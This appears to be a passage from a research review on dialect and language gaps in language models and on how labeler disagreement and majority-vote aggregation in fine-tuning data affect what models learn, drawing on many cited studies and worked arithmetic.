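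In Smith's (2026) interview, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains that the bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words and may not appear in the text it produces, so tests that examine only the model's answers can miss it. Yang cites earlier evidence that, after preference training, models can show covert prejudice against African American English without any overt prejudice. However, the adjectives do not show how often a tenant-screening tool would reject someone. Measuring that would require testing the tool's decisions on whole applications.

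The same problem occurs with speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave higher scores to American and British speakers than to Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

### Do these gaps come from pretraining or from SFT?

Base models already predict dialect less well than standard English. Yang measured the cross-entropy of nine base models on the problems in African American English and in standard English, and every model's was higher for African American English, by an average of 0.56. A token of the dialect version therefore received roughly 57% of the probability of a token of the standard version (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). None of these models had been through SFT, so SFT cannot have created this gap.

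Yang also examined how training on each text would change a base model's parameters. Texts with similar lessons might be expected to move the parameters in similar directions, but the directions for the two dialect versions of the same problem had a similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Models might learn poorly across dialects, but different spellings would also lower the similarity, even if the model learned the same fact from both versions, because the measure covers the prediction of every token in the text.

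Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show at which stage the differences arise. Better evidence comes from studies that changed the training data and measured the result.

#### Teaching models to recognise dialects

Oh and colleagues generated conversations in nine national varieties of English, using rules that native linguists had checked. They asked models to name the dialect of a conversation and to choose the reply in the right dialect from several candidates. The best of 17 models averaged only about 70%. Canadian English was especially hard. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it in 33% of cases and called it American in 31%.

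Oh and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on about 365,000 examples of the two tasks. Accuracy on conversations with a single exchange rose from 30% to about 90%, above that of much larger models. Qwen chose the right reply 47% of the time after training on 1.2% of the examples and 93% of the time after training on 10%. The researchers also excluded from the test the words they had built the training conversations around, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

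This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to recognise dialects. But the same process generated the training examples and the test, and the gain was much smaller on natural text. Qwen improved from 38.9% to 58.3% on passages from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The experiment also does not show that a lack of dialect in earlier SFT data caused the weakness, because extra training can fix a problem that began in pretraining. A model that can label a sentence as Nigerian English may still misunderstand it.

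#### Writing in a dialect

Models may know more of a dialect than they normally use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests two ways of making six models match the user's dialect. One is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. When an opening was in dialect, LoRA raised the share of dialect endings the models chose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

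The other method, activation steering, involves no training. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activations for African American English and for standard English, and added it to the activations while the model ran. This raised the share of dialect endings by 18 to 24 points and barely affected choices after standard openings. The models must already have learned a good deal about the dialect. A larger or better fine-tuning set might have closed the gap between the methods, so the result does not show the most that SFT can do.

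In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) studied dialect across successive stages of training. They began with continual pretraining, in which a finished model resumes pretraining on new text. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned some copies on ordinary responses and others on responses rewritten with Multi-VALUE in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, with 11,800 to 18,400 examples for each dialect.

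The models wrote with almost no trace of dialect after continual pretraining, and dialect appeared only after SFT on the rewritten responses. Human judges compared answers from the dialect-trained Llama with those from the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Excluding ties, they found the dialect-trained answers more dialectal in 87% of comparisons for Northern British English and 84% for Indian English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is about chance level.

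Of these experiments, *DiaLLM* is the strongest evidence that reference responses determine which variety a model writes in, but it has several weaknesses. The two kinds of SFT used different sets of examples, so dialect was not the only difference between them. The texts for continual pretraining were mostly formal, such as legal proceedings and academic writing, and may have contained little dialect. Each variety had only two judges, who often disagreed.

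The judges also decided which answer was more dialectal, not which was better. One Northern British answer included advice that aligned "with me core values". The speakers Oh and colleagues consulted disliked such replies. SFT can clearly make a model write in dialect, but training on responses made by rules may teach it a caricature of the dialect.

#### Adding a language

For a language that a model barely knows, continual pretraining can do much more. Zamir and colleagues continued pretraining Gemma 3 on 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Each collection was about one-third original text in the language, one-third text machine-translated from English and one-third English text. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter models before any SFT on the new language. The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

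| Measure | Chichewa, before | Chichewa, after | Māori, before | Māori, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 40.0 | 51.8 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| General knowledge, professionally translated | 50.8 | 55.3 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Translation into English | 40.4 | 48.0 | 37.3 | 49.8 |
| Translation from English | 23.2 | 48.7 | 21.1 | 49.6 |

Translation from English, which requires writing in the new language, improved most. The average may make the models look better than they are, because machine translation produced most of the tests and part of the training text. The gain was smaller on the general knowledge questions, which professionals had translated.

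These results support a causal claim about continual pretraining, since the same models improved before SFT began. They say little about what SFT adds. After SFT, Zamir and colleagues combined each new model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma by adding up changes to the parameters:

final model = base + α × (Google's instruction-tuned model − base) + β × (new-language model − base)

The numbers α and β set how much of each change to include. The first bracket is the change from Google's own later training, and the second is the combined change from continual pretraining and SFT. The final 4-billion-parameter models averaged 50.9 in Chichewa and 48.4 in Māori, against about 37 for Google's instruction-tuned model in each language, but these scores don't show how much of the gain came from SFT.

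*DiaLLM* and the Chichewa and Māori experiments measured different things, which may be why they seem to point to different stages of training. A translation test specifies the output language, so it measures ability. Painter and colleagues asked casual questions, such as what small things can brighten up a rough day, and looked at which variety the model used by default. The most likely explanation is that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability in a language or dialect, while SFT strongly affects whether the model uses it without being asked to.

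To measure directly how much of the gap SFT causes, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts and answers, but write some of the examples in dialect for one copy only. Speakers of the dialect would then write the test questions. None of these teams ran that experiment, so SFT's share of the gap remains unknown.

Some languages have too little text even for continual pretraining. Zamir and colleagues placed the boundary at around five million words and tested Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. They trained a translation system to turn Inuktitut prompts into English and the model's answers back into Inuktitut. Accuracy was about 14% higher than when the model worked in Inuktitut directly. However, any translation mistake passes into the answer, so the quality of the answers depends on a translation system that itself has very little text to learn from.

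### Tasks that the data leave out

SFT does not need an example of every task. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages that its data barely contained. Training on ordinary English responses can also help with dialect, though how well it generalises varies between models. In *DiaLLM*, it raised Qwen's accuracy on language tests in African American English from 50.3% to 65.6%, compared with 56.1% for the original model before continual pretraining. Part of this gain was a general improvement, because accuracy on the standard versions of the tests also rose, from 59.1% to 64.0%. Llama gained less on the dialect tests, from 38.8% to 43.8%, and Gemma rose only from 42.3% to 43.7%, far below its original 52.8%.

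The choice of pretrained model can matter in the same way for a single task. *DIA-HARM* (2026) tests systems that detect disinformation in 50 dialects of English. A classifier built on the multilingual model mDeBERTa scored an average of 97.2% on dialects other than the one used to train it, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Some classifiers built on English-only models, such as RoBERTa, failed badly on mixed content. Pretraining on many languages may make a classifier less dependent on the wording of its training examples, although mDeBERTa and RoBERTa also differ in other ways.

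Transfer between closely related tasks can work in one direction and fail in the other. Oh and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on their two dialect tasks. Learning to choose a reply in the right dialect made the model 16 to 19.5 points better at naming the dialect in single-exchange conversations, though it had seen no examples of that task. Learning to name the dialect made the model an average of 10.6 points worse at choosing replies.

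Their explanation is that choosing a reply requires the model to compare several candidates closely, which teaches it how the dialects differ. A model can often name a dialect from one telling word and learn little else. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but it does show that data about a subject may fail to prepare a model for a different task on the same subject. A developer with thousands of examples labeled "Nigerian English" could not assume that training on them would improve the model's answers to Nigerian users.

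Narrow training can also damage skills that its examples do not use. In *DiaLLM*, Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 70.0% to 55.9% after continual pretraining on varieties of English, and ordinary SFT left it at 53.7%. Llama's score barely changed.

A model can score lower on a test without having lost the skill. Painter and colleagues next gave Qwen preference training with pairs of responses, one in dialect and the other its standard English original. The pairs were not designed to teach reasoning, but Qwen's score rose to 74.2%, above its starting score. The researchers could not explain the recovery, and the other models did not recover as much. Qwen may still have been able to solve the problems but temporarily stopped giving its answers in the form the test required.

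## When labelers disagree, is one of them wrong?

A developer who recruits labelers from more places, to fill gaps in dialects and languages, will probably find that they disagree more often. A developer would want to correct any mistakes but might want to keep both answers where both are defensible, so it helps to know why people disagree. There are at least five reasons:

- Slips. A tired labeler who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks the claim as false.
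- Unclear guidelines. The instructions ask for a rating of "quality", which one labeler takes to mean accuracy and another takes to mean friendliness.
- An ambiguous item. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar doesn't settle whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- Different knowledge. A labeler with medical training marks as true the claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. A labeler without it marks the claim as false.
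- Different values or taste. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model answers in 356 words and another in 53. Some labelers like the detail and others find it tiresome.

The examples about Venus, the bird and vitamin D come from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), and the necklace question comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The slip is clearly an error. The labeler who rejected the vitamin D claim was also wrong, though in good faith. Where the guidelines are unclear, whoever wrote them is at fault. Nobody is wrong about how long an answer about necklaces should be.

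### From noise to an end in itself

For a long time, most developers assumed that each example had one true label and that a labeler who chose another had made an error. They therefore took a majority vote or threw out the examples on which labelers disagreed.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepted that this works when people mostly agree, such as on whether a photo contains a bird. It works less well when the question is whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, but still counted slips of attention as errors. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

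Researchers had written about disputed labels before this term existed, since at least 2005, under names such as "hard cases" and "contested labels". Plank cites a 2019 study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Plank brought this work together and argued that variation affects training and testing as well as data collection. At this stage the case for keeping variation was mainly practical, because variation contains information that could make models more accurate or less overconfident.

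Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *Position* and argue that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the diversity of human values. On this view, erasing defensible judgements from a dataset is a loss even if the model's test scores stay the same.

One of their examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The first sentence says that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 labelers, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and 1 contradiction.

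The 17 have a reasonable case, since what is generally true of technology might not be true of electronics. But their reading doesn't seem to reflect different values, so the example supports keeping variation as information more than as an end in itself. The moral argument is stronger for questions such as whether an assistant should help with a risky request. The single vote for contradiction may have been a slip. Xu and colleagues want developers to reduce errors like that, but they acknowledge that it is still hard to reliably tell errors from variation.

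### What labelers believe and what they write

Chew and colleagues use a framework borrowed from survey research to separate two reasons that labels vary. The first is that a person's answers can change even when the truth stays the same. For example, someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one survey and four in the next. The second is that labelers can differ in what they believe the right label to be.

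The first part is the labeler's belief about an item:

belief = shared reading of the item + this labeler's own stable departure from it

The second part is how reliably the label expresses that belief. This reliability depends on the item's difficulty, the labeler's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue.

Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two labelers who judge twice whether a remark is offensive and later review their own labels.

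| Remark | Labeler A | Labeler B | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | Offensive both times, and stands by it | Not offensive both times, and stands by it | They hold different beliefs |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | Offensive both times, and stands by it | Not offensive both times, but later rejects this | Both find sarcasm offensive, but B tends to miss it |
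| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Not offensive both times, and stands by it | Offensive, then not offensive, and rejects the first label | B had a momentary lapse |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | Offensive, then not offensive, and rejects both | Not offensive, then offensive, and rejects both | The remark is too ambiguous without context |

After one round of labeling, all four remarks have one vote for "offensive" and one for "not offensive". A developer who collected only those labels could not tell the four cases apart.

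Some arithmetic shows how much a second round can help. Suppose that A and B share a belief about 80 of 100 remarks and differ about the other 20, and that each writes down what they believe 90% of the time. When they share a belief, their labels differ only if exactly one of them slips, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. When their beliefs differ, their labels differ if both express their beliefs or both slip, with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expected disagreements are therefore:

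- 80 × 0.18 = 14.4 from slips
- 20 × 0.82 = 16.4 from different beliefs

Almost half the disagreements come from slips, even though both labelers are fairly careful. Suppose they label everything again and the developer keeps only the disagreements in which both repeat their first label. About 1.3 disagreements from slips remain, compared with 13.1 from different beliefs, so roughly 91% of the repeated disagreements come from different beliefs.

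The calculation assumes that slips are independent, so someone who slips once is no more likely to slip on the same remark again. Labeler B's trouble with sarcasm breaks that assumption. Because B makes the same mistake every time, it looks like a belief.

### How much disagreement comes from mistakes?

Because most SFT prompts have only one response, the best figures on disagreement come from preference data. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four labelers per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers per pair. They counted a pair as disputed if labelers preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties.

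By this count, labelers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The rate across both datasets is about 31%, which matches the "over 30%" that Xu and colleagues report.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, which they grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

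| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
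| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Even a simple request can be unclear, such as one to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One response describes its qualities as a server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request.

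The table doesn't show what share of the disagreements comes from labeling error, although Xu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that pure labeling error explains fewer than 25% of them. The table's "errors" are mistakes in the models' responses, such as false statements, which one labeler may have missed or taken less seriously than another. It has no category for a labeler who clicked the wrong button.

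The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations. When one response is much longer than the other, length will look like a plausible cause whatever the labeler was thinking. Three of the researchers checked the categories by classifying 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). The study is good evidence that reasonable people often prefer different answers, but weak evidence about how often labelers make mistakes.

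How a developer asks the question also affects which labelers disagree and what they disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge two responses to each of 720 prompts. Two students judged each pair in two formats at different times. In one format they rated each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and said how much better it was.

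Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed strongly about mostly different examples in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of that would arise by chance. Few examples were therefore ambiguous in both formats.

The students were not very consistent with themselves either. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct choices agreed (59%). Many of the mismatches involved a tie, and outright reversals were less common within one person (12%) than between two people (19%). Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so stricter guidelines might have produced more consistent answers.

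### Telling errors from variation

The simplest check is to have the same person label the same text twice. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of grammar in medieval Latin documents, got this check without extra work because the documents repeat phrases. It reports that its one labeler chose the same part of speech for repeated phrases 99.3% of the time, often weeks or months apart. This result makes frequent slips unlikely, at least on those phrases, which are also the easiest to label consistently. It doesn't show that another expert would have chosen the same labels.

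It is also hard to interpret a labeler's disagreement with their own earlier labels. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence but began one step apart. Random slips would not produce that pattern, so the expert had probably settled on a different reading of the whole story.

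Labelers may also change their answers because they have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave to the same texts before and after a long job identifying techniques of social influence. If practice makes people better at the task, some of their changed labels will be improvements, and a developer would be wrong to treat every change as carelessness.

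#### Written reasons

Asking labelers to explain their choices can expose mistakes that the labels alone would not reveal. In *VariErr NLI*, a dataset built to separate errors from variation, one item pairs a statement that an unnamed "they" made little effort to convert local people, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, with a statement that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local people. All four labelers chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both statements "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither statement suggests this, so the entailment label was almost certainly a mistake.

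Labelers' reasons can show differences that don't appear in their labels. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge 225 statements twice, once against a written caption and once against the photo it described. The pattern of disagreement changed on 170 statements, and for these the researchers compared each labeler's two reasons. In 157 of the 850 pairs, the labeler had kept the same label but given a different reason. Reasons are less useful when they are short or generic, and people can write a plausible reason for a wrong label.

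Their results also suggest that labelers' confidence is a poor way to detect their errors. On a scale from 1 to 6, labelers' average confidence in their judgements of the captions was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two, so people on both sides of a split were still fairly sure. More information did not reliably settle disputes either. When labelers saw the photo, disagreement fell for 63 statements but rose for 85.

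#### A second round of review

In the most thorough method, labelers give reasons for their labels and review those reasons later. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four labelers judge 500 pairs of sentences, giving each pair one or more labels and each label a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason for it.

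Of 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, 129 (about 15%) were errors by this definition. Removing everything that labelers had rejected in their own work raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. The average number of different labels per pair fell from about 1.8 to 1.5, so mistakes explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier labelers disagreed, so the 15% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary data.

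Keeping only the labels that most of the other labelers accepted raised agreement further, to 0.69. Part of that rise is automatic, because deleting unpopular labels increases agreement whether or not the labels were wrong.

The method can reject a label that other careful readers would defend. In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5. One labeler chose contradiction and later rejected that choice, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three labelers thought the original reason made sense. The method can also keep a wrong label, since a labeler who misunderstands the task in the same way twice will approve the mistake. Because labelers saw one another's reasons during the review, some may have changed their minds rather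 than noticed a mistake.

It is also expensive. Each labeler spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of labor per pair for the team. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the errors, by ranking all 878 labels from most to least suspicious:

| Method of ranking | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | About 15 |
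| Tracking a small model's predictions during training | 18 to 24 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| GPT-4, with the written reasons | 46 |
| Approval by the other labelers | 47 |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, did almost as well as the labelers' colleagues, but it relied on reasons that people had spent hours writing. Even the best methods were wrong about more than half of the 100 labels they flagged, so a developer who deleted them all would have removed mostly labels that someone stood by.

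Chew and colleagues later used the same data to test their framework. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they defined it as a label that the labeler who gave it rejected, errors varied little across items but greatly across labelers. They conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than a single shared truth.

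Chew and colleagues' figures look more mixed than that. They also modeled who accepted whose labels and split the variation by source. The variance was 1.16 for how readily people accepted labels, 0.94 for differences between items, and only 0.23 for particular pairs of people understanding each other unusually well or badly. That last component would best show shared ways of reading. Some of the four may simply have been stricter reviewers. Chew and colleagues also note that two people can agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

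### What a model learns from contradictory labels

Suppose that an SFT dataset contains ten nearly identical film reviews, and that labelers called seven of them negative and three positive. If the model gives "negative" a probability of p, its average loss on these examples is

loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.39 if the model is 99% sure of "negative". Training therefore pushes the model away from certainty and towards the proportions in the data, much as a soft label of 70% negative would.

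The answer a user sees depends on how the developer has the model choose from these probabilities. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will label every such review negative. If it samples from its probabilities, it will label about three in ten positive, and a user who asks twice may get opposite answers. Either way, the user doesn't learn that people disagreed. The model would also learn the same 30% whether those labels came from careless clicking or careful reading.

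This result holds only if the model treats the prompts as the same. Real prompts usually differ in some detail, and a large model that sees them repeatedly can memorise each label separately. It might also learn a false rule, such as that reviews containing a certain word are positive.

Experiments with conflicting facts show a similar split. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued pretraining four language models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 people, the data contained two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. They trained comparison models without the contradictory versions.

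They then examined how certain the models' predictions were at each internal layer. In GPT-2 XL, certainty rose through the middle layers in both versions. In the last few layers, the comparison model put almost all its probability on one answer, while the predictions of the model trained on conflicting facts became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models followed the same pattern. The experiment used continued pretraining on facts, so it is only indirect evidence about SFT on disputed labels, but both kinds of training reward the model for predicting the next token.

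Conflicting labels can also make SFT look less successful than it was. When two examples give opposite labels to the same prompt, no model can reliably reproduce both, so a failure on one of them need not mean that training went wrong. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on their own training examples, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, the models still failed consistently on an average of 15.3% of the examples. Xue and colleagues identify five causes, including conflicting labels, gaps in the base model's knowledge and the loss of earlier lessons during training, so conflicting labels account for only part of the 15.3%.

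### Can models predict where people will disagree?

Developers could save a lot of money if a model could predict which examples labelers will disagree on, because they could pay for extra labelers only on those examples. Standard reward models, which score responses in preference training, are poor at this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs of responses on which labelers strongly disagreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Versions the researchers redesigned to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is still far from reliable.

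General language models have had mixed results at predicting how labelers will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models with 8 to 671 billion parameters the original labeling guidelines and asked how people would divide when labeling hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. Asking a model for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

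Some of the models were trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the most disputed examples, they did better than comparable models trained on human preferences in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the preference-trained models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause of the poor results. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which two of the models diverged. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable answers had reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the other had taken people's different backgrounds into account.

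Even the best predictions were not very accurate. In the most disputed set, the minority made up between a third and a half of the labelers, so always guessing "50%" would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points. The best large models were off by an average of 16 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models weren't told that every example in this set was disputed. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

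Much smaller models trained on several people's labels for each example often predicted disagreement better than the large models. On randomly chosen examples, the better of two small models was more accurate than every large model on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, chatbot preferences, its predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model). The small models also needed thousands of examples with repeated labels, which a typical SFT dataset doesn't have.

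## What happens to minority judgements when labels are merged into one?

Most developers merge labelers' judgements into one label before training, usually by majority vote, whether the labelers disagree by mistake or for good reason. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) gives an example from a collection of Yelp reviews. Five labelers read the sentence "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich." Four called it negative and one neutral, so the final label is "negative", the same as if all five had agreed.

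### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that 30% of people would call sentences like this neutral, and that a developer picks labelers at random. With one labeler per sentence, about 30% of the labels will be "neutral". With three labelers, "neutral" needs at least two votes, which happens with a probability of

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

| Labelers per sentence | Final labels that are "neutral" | Sentences on which the labelers disagree |
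|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | None visible |
| 3 | 21.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 83% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 98% |

If one randomly chosen labeler labels each sentence, the minority reading keeps its frequency across the dataset, but nobody can see which sentences are contested. A panel of eleven reveals almost every contested sentence, but taking the majority vote discards that information. As panels grow, the minority's share of the final labels approaches zero. Keeping the vote counts with the final labels would avoid the loss without extra labeling.

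Small groups lose even more often. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and all its members hold a view that everyone else rejects, about 27% of three-person panels will include at least one member, but the group's view will win in only 2.8% of all such panels. With five labelers, it will win in 0.9%. A larger panel is therefore more likely to include someone from the group but less likely to choose the group's view as the label.

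Most written reference responses come from one person, so they resemble the first row of the table, except that developers don't pick their labelers at random. Voting matters mainly when the reference response is itself a label, such as "negative" or "toxic".

The vote also changes how confident a model becomes. A model that learns from individual labels in this example should give "negative" a probability of about 70%. If it learns from the votes of five labelers, it should give about 84%, because "negative" wins the vote that often. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) proved a general version of this for simple classifiers in *How many labelers do you have?*. A classifier trained on majority labels learns roughly how likely a label is to win the vote, and becomes more overconfident as the number of labelers rises. In their experiments on real data, such classifiers were overconfident and made more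 errors than classifiers trained on all the labels.

### Whose judgements lose?

Real panels of labelers are not random samples. *HateXplain* contains about 20,000 social media posts, each with three labels. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that one very active labeler contributed to the final label of 5,730 of these posts, about 28%.

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well each labeler's answers matched the majority label in eight tasks. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was below 0.3 for 27 of 82 labelers on "disgust" and for around a third of nearly 1,500 labelers on sentiment. Some of them may have been careless, but the majority label is a poor summary of a panel's views when a third of the panel agrees with it so weakly.

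The sentiment data also included labelers' backgrounds. White labelers had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black labelers 0.37. Gender and political affiliation made no statistically significant difference. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Race is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular labeler will be outvoted, even though Black labelers were outvoted somewhat more often on average.

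### Experiments since 2019

Much of the concern about merged labels began with African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example of Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a text is. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

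Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers. Tweets with vocabulary typical of African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". Of the tweets that labelers had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users.

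To find out why, the researchers had crowd workers label 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without extra information, workers said a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Missing context probably explains some of the original labels, though some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

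This work doesn't isolate the effect of voting. When most labelers misread a dialect, a single random labeler will usually misread it too. Voting makes the problem worse by removing the few labels from people who understood the tweet. With more labelers from the same pool, voting would remove those labels more reliably.

#### Training on separate labels

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested aggregation more directly in *Dealing with Disagreements*. They noted that voting can make labels inconsistent even when every labeler is consistent. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another doesn't, the phrase will have both labels in the data.

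Researchers trained one model on majority labels and another to predict each labeler's answer separately, combining those predictions by vote only at the end. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, the second model matched the majority's hate speech labels better, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 compared with 57.3 for the first. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. On six further tasks, each about one emotion in Reddit comments, the second model did better on joy and sadness and worse on the other four, though the two models' results mostly overlapped.

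The model trained on separate labels was therefore about as accurate as the one trained on merged labels, and sometimes more accurate. But both models were scored against the majority label, so this comparison can't show whether either represented minority judgements well. The clearer advantage of training on separate labels was that the model's predictions also showed where labelers would disagree.

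#### When the majority is not the target

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) ask whose judgement should count when a comment attacks a particular group. They argue that members of that group suffer the harm and often understand it best, but may be only one or two of the five people who rate the comment.

One system predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group would rate it. It uses the comment, labelers' demographic details and their answers to a survey about life online. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, its average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59, which is 22% lower than the 0.76 for a model given only the text.

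The system could flag comments where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, for a person to review. It first has to identify the group correctly, but in a check of 100 comments it named exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues also warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, or using predicted opinions instead of recruiting its members.

#### What the minority labels contain

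Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined the labels that voting removes. In one dataset, labelers sorted sexist posts into eleven kinds. One post joked that a woman who had driven into a garage door showed women were "quite good at stunt work". The majority labeled it a descriptive attack, while the minority recognised a backhanded compliment. Five harder-to-spot kinds of sexism, including threats and dehumanisation, made up 26% of the labels chosen by the fewest people but 11% of majority labels.

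On a second dataset, they trained one model on majority labels and another on the labels that the fewest people had chosen. In the majority labels, 31.5% of the posts were marked sexist, compared with 34.3% in the minority labels. But when the researchers used the language model RoBERTa, the majority-trained version classified 28.3% of posts as sexist and the minority-trained version 48.6%. A small difference in labels can therefore lead to a large difference in a model's behaviour. However, the minority-trained model's output also matched the labels it was trained on much less well than the majority-trained model's did, so some of its extra positives were probably errors.

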